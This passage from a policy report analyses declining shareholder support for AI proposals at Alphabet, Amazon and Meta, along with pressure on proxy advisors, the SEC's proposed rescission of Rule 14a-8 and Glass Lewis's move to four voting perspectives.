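It may also have pulled down the average for 2026. Glass Lewis counted at least ten AI proposals at the three companies that year. If there were exactly ten and the 7.6% average includes the council, leaving it out would raise the average to about 8.4%, still lower than the 9.8% in 2025.

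### Why support has fallen

Glass Lewis suggests that investors dislike prescriptive proposals, which tell a board how to organize its work instead of requesting information. The vote on Alphabet's audit committee is consistent with this view, though Glass Lewis adds that investors may also have worried about overloading an already busy committee.

But the effect may be smaller than the 3.7% figure makes it look, because support among shareholders other than the founders was about 8%. PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC* records 10.3% support for a proposal seeking an outside assessment of how Amazon's board oversees AI's risks to human rights. That proposal did only slightly better, even though it would have left the board free to organize oversight as it liked.

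Prescriptive proposals also can't explain much of the drop between 2024 and 2025, which was by far the larger one. Proposal 10, for instance, only requested a report. Inspire's proposals at US companies had averaged 1.5% support in the first half of 2024, and more proposals from unpopular sponsors would lower average support even if no investor changed its mind.

The results for repeated proposals suggest that few investors changed their minds after 2025. Support for the data-sourcing report barely changed at Alphabet or Meta. At Amazon, support for the climate report fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. ICCR's *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals*, from a coalition of faith-based and other investors, gives the 2025 result as 23.2%, which would make the drop larger. So most of the change in average support from 2025 to 2026 probably comes from which proposals were on the ballot. Amazon alone left off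 seven proposals in 2026, after the SEC stopped reviewing most decisions to exclude them.

Better disclosure could also explain the lower support. Companies publish more about AI than they used to, so investors may see less need for another report. But boards were already making this argument when support was higher. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) describes proposals for reports on AI-generated misinformation. Meta's board called the requested report "unnecessary" because of the company's existing work, and Alphabet's board gave a similar answer. If the new disclosures were satisfying investors, support for the repeated proposals should also have fallen more than it did.

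The retreat of the largest asset managers better explains the earlier drop. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals amid a political backlash in the US. In May 2025, the three together owned 17.6% of Alphabet. If their holdings were split between voting and non-voting shares in the usual proportion, they controlled about 8% of all votes, or a sixth of the votes the founders didn't hold. If all three switched from yes to no, support for a proposal at Alphabet would fall by about eight percentage points.

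Records of how the three voted on each AI proposal would show how much of the drop they caused. The drop fits a wider decline in support for environmental and social proposals. But Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, a summary of ISS research, reports that support for AI proposals fell less sharply than that, except for a small number about the environment. ISS also counted some proposals that never mention AI but were filed at AI companies, so its results aren't directly comparable with Glass Lewis's averages for three companies.

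## Pressure on proxy advisors and the end of the single benchmark policy

The SEC wants to rescind the rule that secures a place on the ballot for shareholder proposals, including those on AI. State and federal officials are also pursuing proxy advisors, partly over their advice on environmental and social questions. Glass Lewis is preparing to replace its single benchmark policy with four sets of recommendations.

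### The dispute over proxy advice

Critics of proxy advisors say that two firms sway too many votes, use that influence to promote social causes, and let asset managers hand off a duty they owe to their clients. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) puts some of the blame on regulators, including the SEC, where Daly heads the division that deals with asset managers. In 1988, the Department of Labor told pension managers that voting shares was part of their duty to the people whose money they invest, and the SEC adopted a similar principle for asset managers in 2003. Managers came to think they should vote on everything. Proxy advisors offered a cheap way to do so, and the SEC encouraged managers to use them with letters, since withdrawn, suggesting that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes.

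Defenders reply that clients choose their own policies and can overrule any recommendation. When Glass Lewis (2025) sued Texas over a new law, it described its core business as speech, which the US Constitution protects. Defenders also argue that small investors need affordable research, and that without it, many would probably back the board every time or not vote.

The complaint about social causes fits the AI guideline poorly, because Glass Lewis generally opposes directors under it only after shareholders have suffered material harm. The firm also cited business risks to justify supporting two AI proposals at Alphabet. A critic could still say that one of the proposals, on the human rights effects of advertising, was a social cause described in financial terms.

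### Influence or agreement?

Counting how often investors vote as Glass Lewis recommends would overstate its influence. If a director skips half the board's meetings, many shareholders will vote against that director whatever an advisor says. Glass Lewis also surveys investors before it revises its guidelines, so some of the agreement comes from the firm following its clients.

Researchers can estimate the influence of a recommendation by comparing votes on either side of a cutoff. Glass Lewis opposes directors who attend fewer than 75% of their meetings, but a director who attended 74% is hardly different from one who attended 76%. If support drops sharply between them, the recommendation is a likely cause. Other advisors and investors may use the same cutoff, though, so the drop could reflect their combined effect. The AI guideline has no numerical cutoff, so this method can't measure its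 influence.

In the 2025 vote on a proposal about Alphabet's training data, only about a quarter of the votes that the founders didn't control went the way Glass Lewis recommended. That share is a rough upper limit on the firm's influence on that vote, since some supporters would presumably have agreed with the sponsor anyway.

The result is hard to reconcile with Daly's claim that recommendations can become "industry-wide fiats", and Daly gives no voting figures to support that claim. But one proposal can't settle the question, and an advisor that moves even a tenth of the votes could decide a close election.

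### States, courts and federal agencies

In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 2337, which targets proxy advice not given solely in shareholders' financial interest, including any advice that takes a "nonfinancial" factor into account, such as an environmental or social goal. A proxy advisor giving such advice would have to disclose this to its clients and the company, and publish a statement on its website. The Texas Attorney General's *Defendant’s Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) defends the law as consumer protection for investors who pay for advice.

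ISS and Glass Lewis both sued. On August 29, 2025, three days before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge temporarily barred Texas from enforcing it against either firm, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025). Texas dropped its appeal that November. The judge had planned a trial for February 2026, but as of June the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton* listed no final judgment.

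If Texas eventually wins, the law could affect advice on AI. Suppose Glass Lewis supported a proposal for a human rights assessment of AI at Tesla, which is based in Texas. Glass Lewis might have to publish a statement that its advice was not purely financial, even if it also saw a risk to Tesla's profits.

At least thirteen states have proposed or enacted disclosure requirements for proxy advisors, according to Waldman, Lesnick and colleagues in *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry*. Starting in late 2025, the attorneys general of Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia sued ISS under antitrust or consumer protection law, accusing it of promoting sustainability over investors' returns. No court had ruled on the merits by August 2026, when Morrison Foerster published *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor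 Scrutiny*.

On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop reviewing most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. The staff's answers were never legally binding, and Rule 14a-8 did not change, so a company still needs valid grounds to exclude a proposal. But a sponsor who disagrees with an exclusion now has little choice except to go to court.

In the same month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, reportedly began investigating ISS and Glass Lewis. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order on "Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors". ISS had a German owner at the time, and Glass Lewis had Canadian owners. The order directs the SEC and other agencies to review their rules and examine the industry's practices. Proxy advisors face new duties only if an agency acts on the order.

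On August 5, 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter to ISS that said it had "no current intention" of challenging the firm under antitrust law. The department had understood that ISS would advise only on voting rights and corporate governance, and it now objects that ISS also sells consulting to companies. The department also raised concerns about how much of the market ISS and Glass Lewis control.

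The withdrawal is not an enforcement action or a finding that ISS broke the law. Morrison Foerster notes that the department said voting on a proxy advisor's recommendation does not by itself raise competition concerns. The letter covered only ISS, so Glass Lewis lost no assurance when it was withdrawn. But Glass Lewis also sells services to companies, and the department could raise the same objection to its business.

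### The plan to rescind Rule 14a-8

The SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 on September 16, 2026. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) argues that Congress never gave the commission the authority to make such a rule. The public could comment until November 20. As of early December the SEC had not adopted a final rule, so Rule 14a-8 remained in force. Behar (2026), in *As You Sow CEO*, considers adoption likely because Republican appointees hold every seat on the commission. Behar runs As You Sow, a nonprofit that campaigns through shareholder proposals.

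The SEC estimates that rescission would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie (2026) objects in *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the plan, that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits of proposals. McRitchie cites research associating the passage of a governance proposal with a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what market movements would predict. The objection is reasonable, but the research is weak evidence about AI proposals, which mostly request reports and win far too little support to pass.

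Rescinding Rule 14a-8 would not ban shareholder proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, SEC Chair Atkins (2026) says that state law should govern them, along with each company's governing documents where the state allows it. State courts would settle many disputes. Atkins expects states that compete to attract companies to develop sensible rules.

That competition might not help sponsors much. Boards usually initiate a company's move to another state, so a state that wants more companies has good reason to write rules that boards like. McRitchie also notes that boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote. If state law allowed it, a board tired of AI proposals might be able to require sponsors to own far more than $2,000 of shares.

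Sponsors could still send out their own voting materials, and Atkins expects more of them to do so, but this would cost far more than having the company print a proposal in its proxy statement. The SEC also plans to change how companies vote on proposals they have left off their forms. Shareholders who return the company's form authorize it to vote for them, sometimes even on matters the form doesn't list. A company now loses that extra authority if the sponsor has asked enough other shareholders for their votes. Under the amendment, it would keep the authority unless a shareholder checked a box to refuse. A sponsor could then pay for a campaign and lose because the company voted against the proposal on behalf of shareholders who had never considered it.

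The SEC (2026) has separately proposed ending notices of exempt solicitation, which shareholders file to argue their case to other investors without asking for authority to vote those investors' shares. Shareholder groups have set up a website, Proxy Open Exchange, to publish proposals that companies exclude, which may keep the arguments public but can't bring the proposals to a vote.

### What this means for AI proposals

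Amazon's recent ballots show how much the SEC's reviews mattered. In 2025, the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed to exclude five, sponsors withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and Glass Lewis found that none went to a vote. At the 2025 rate, two or three would have.

Glass Lewis does not identify the seven, so it is unclear whether any concerned AI. Even after most reviews ended, more AI proposals went to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026 than in any earlier year. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal on any subject that year, and Meta none. Both companies held back by choice, and either could take Amazon's approach next year.

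The number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote in the US fell by 47% between the 2025 and 2026 seasons. Average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds rose from 24.3% to 27.9%, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). Some of that rise probably comes from the change in what was on the ballot, because governance proposals tend to get more support than environmental and social ones.

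A company that excludes an AI proposal can't be sure how Glass Lewis will react. The 2026 benchmark policy discusses the SEC staff's withdrawal but does not explain how Glass Lewis would evaluate such companies, according to Cooley's *Glass Lewis Issues 2026 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025).

If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, companies will still have to elect directors, and those elections will become the main way for many shareholders to object to how a company handles AI. Elections are a poor substitute for shareholder proposals, because Glass Lewis sets a higher bar for opposing a director than for supporting a proposal. Companies also can't tell from a vote against a director whether shareholders were unhappy about training data, AI advertising or something unrelated to AI.

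### Index funds that stop voting

On December 2, 2026, the SEC said that asset managers, which it calls investment advisers, don't have to vote for every client. Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, a manager and a client with a passive strategy, such as an index fund, can agree that the manager will abstain or not vote at all. The guidance interprets managers' existing duties and doesn't require anyone to stop voting.

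A day later, Atkins urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice and to consider whether paying for proxy research suits a low-cost index fund, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Officials could use this to answer the argument that small investors need affordable research, since a fund that doesn't vote needs none. But a fund that doesn't vote would have no say over directors who handle AI badly.

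Such a change could affect votes at AI companies. In 2025, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street controlled about 8% of Alphabet's votes. If they had held the same share in 2026 and not voted, the founders' share of the votes cast would have risen from 52.9% to about 57.5%, assuming everyone else voted. Support for AI proposals might also have risen slightly. If all three opposed the data-sourcing report, support for it would have risen from 12.3% to about 13.4% without their votes.

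Managers can also let a fund's investors decide how it votes, which is called pass-through voting. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered this by mid-2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, but that only a little over 400,000 investors had enrolled. That averages roughly 440 per fund. Participants' preferences also differ. Segal (2026), in *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate*, reports that younger investors at Vanguard chose the ESG option about twice as often as older ones.

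Pass-through voting could reduce the influence of a standard recommendation without ending the need for proxy advisors. Few individual investors will study every ballot, so someone still has to write voting policies for them and apply them to thousands of companies. AI could do some of that work. Glass Lewis' *Reports & Surveys* page offers investors a guide to evaluating AI voting tools. The firm has a commercial interest in the standards it recommends, because it uses AI in its own voting services and has merged with an AI company.

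### Four sets of recommendations

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop basing its research on a single house view. Its chief executive, Bob Mann, said investors' priorities had diverged too far for "one-size-fits-all" advice, and that AI had made it practical to tailor voting to each client. Mann also mentioned "removing the perception of influence", which suggests political criticism played some part. The firm considered a perspective aligned with management and another for active owners, but later dropped both.

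In August 2026, it described four perspectives to clients. Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026) predicts who will use each one and how much it will affect votes on directors and executive pay:

| Perspective | Approach | Likely users | Predicted influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Fundamentals | More flexible on governance if shareholder returns have been strong | Investors that vote mainly to comply with rules | Limited |
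| Foundational Governance | Core governance standards | US index funds and public pension funds | Substantial |
| Global Stewardship | Core standards, plus sustainability risks that are financially material | Global asset managers | Limited |
| Sustainability Focused | Core standards, plus sustainability risks that may become material later or affect a whole portfolio | Sustainability-focused managers, more often in Europe | Negligible |

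Glass Lewis originally planned to end its single benchmark policy in January 2027 but postponed the change to September. Under its timetable, clients could comment on the four perspectives until mid-October 2026, and the full guidelines were due in mid-November. Clients confirm their choices in late July 2027. The benchmark policy covers reports issued through August 2027, so most large companies will first face the new system in spring 2028.

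The short descriptions sent to clients in August don't mention AI, so we can only infer how each perspective would treat it. Proposal 12 at Alphabet, for example, concerned the human rights effects of AI-driven advertising. An analyst using Business Fundamentals would probably oppose it if Alphabet's returns were strong. An analyst using Foundational Governance might also oppose it, because it concerned social harm more than how the board works. Global Stewardship seems closest to Glass Lewis's actual reasoning, which was that investigations into a large part of the business made the risk material. Under Sustainability Focused, an analyst might support the proposal even without investigations.

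The perspectives could also differ on directors, such as those at the imaginary AI developer who ignored a warning about attacks on a power grid. Under the benchmark, only losses to the developer's own shareholders would clearly count. But a pension fund that owns shares in the developer may also own shares in the electricity companies and factories that a blackout would hurt. Sustainability Focused considers risks across a portfolio, so it could plausibly justify a vote against the directors before any attack. Business Fundamentals might give the board more leeway as long as the developer's shares did well.

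Meridian Compensation Partners expects the new system to have little effect on director elections, because most clients already vote through custom policies. It also predicts that Foundational Governance will have substantial influence, which suggests that this perspective could become a new standard policy in practice. If so, the future of the AI guideline will depend largely on whether Glass Lewis treats board oversight of AI as a core governance standard or as a sustainability risk.
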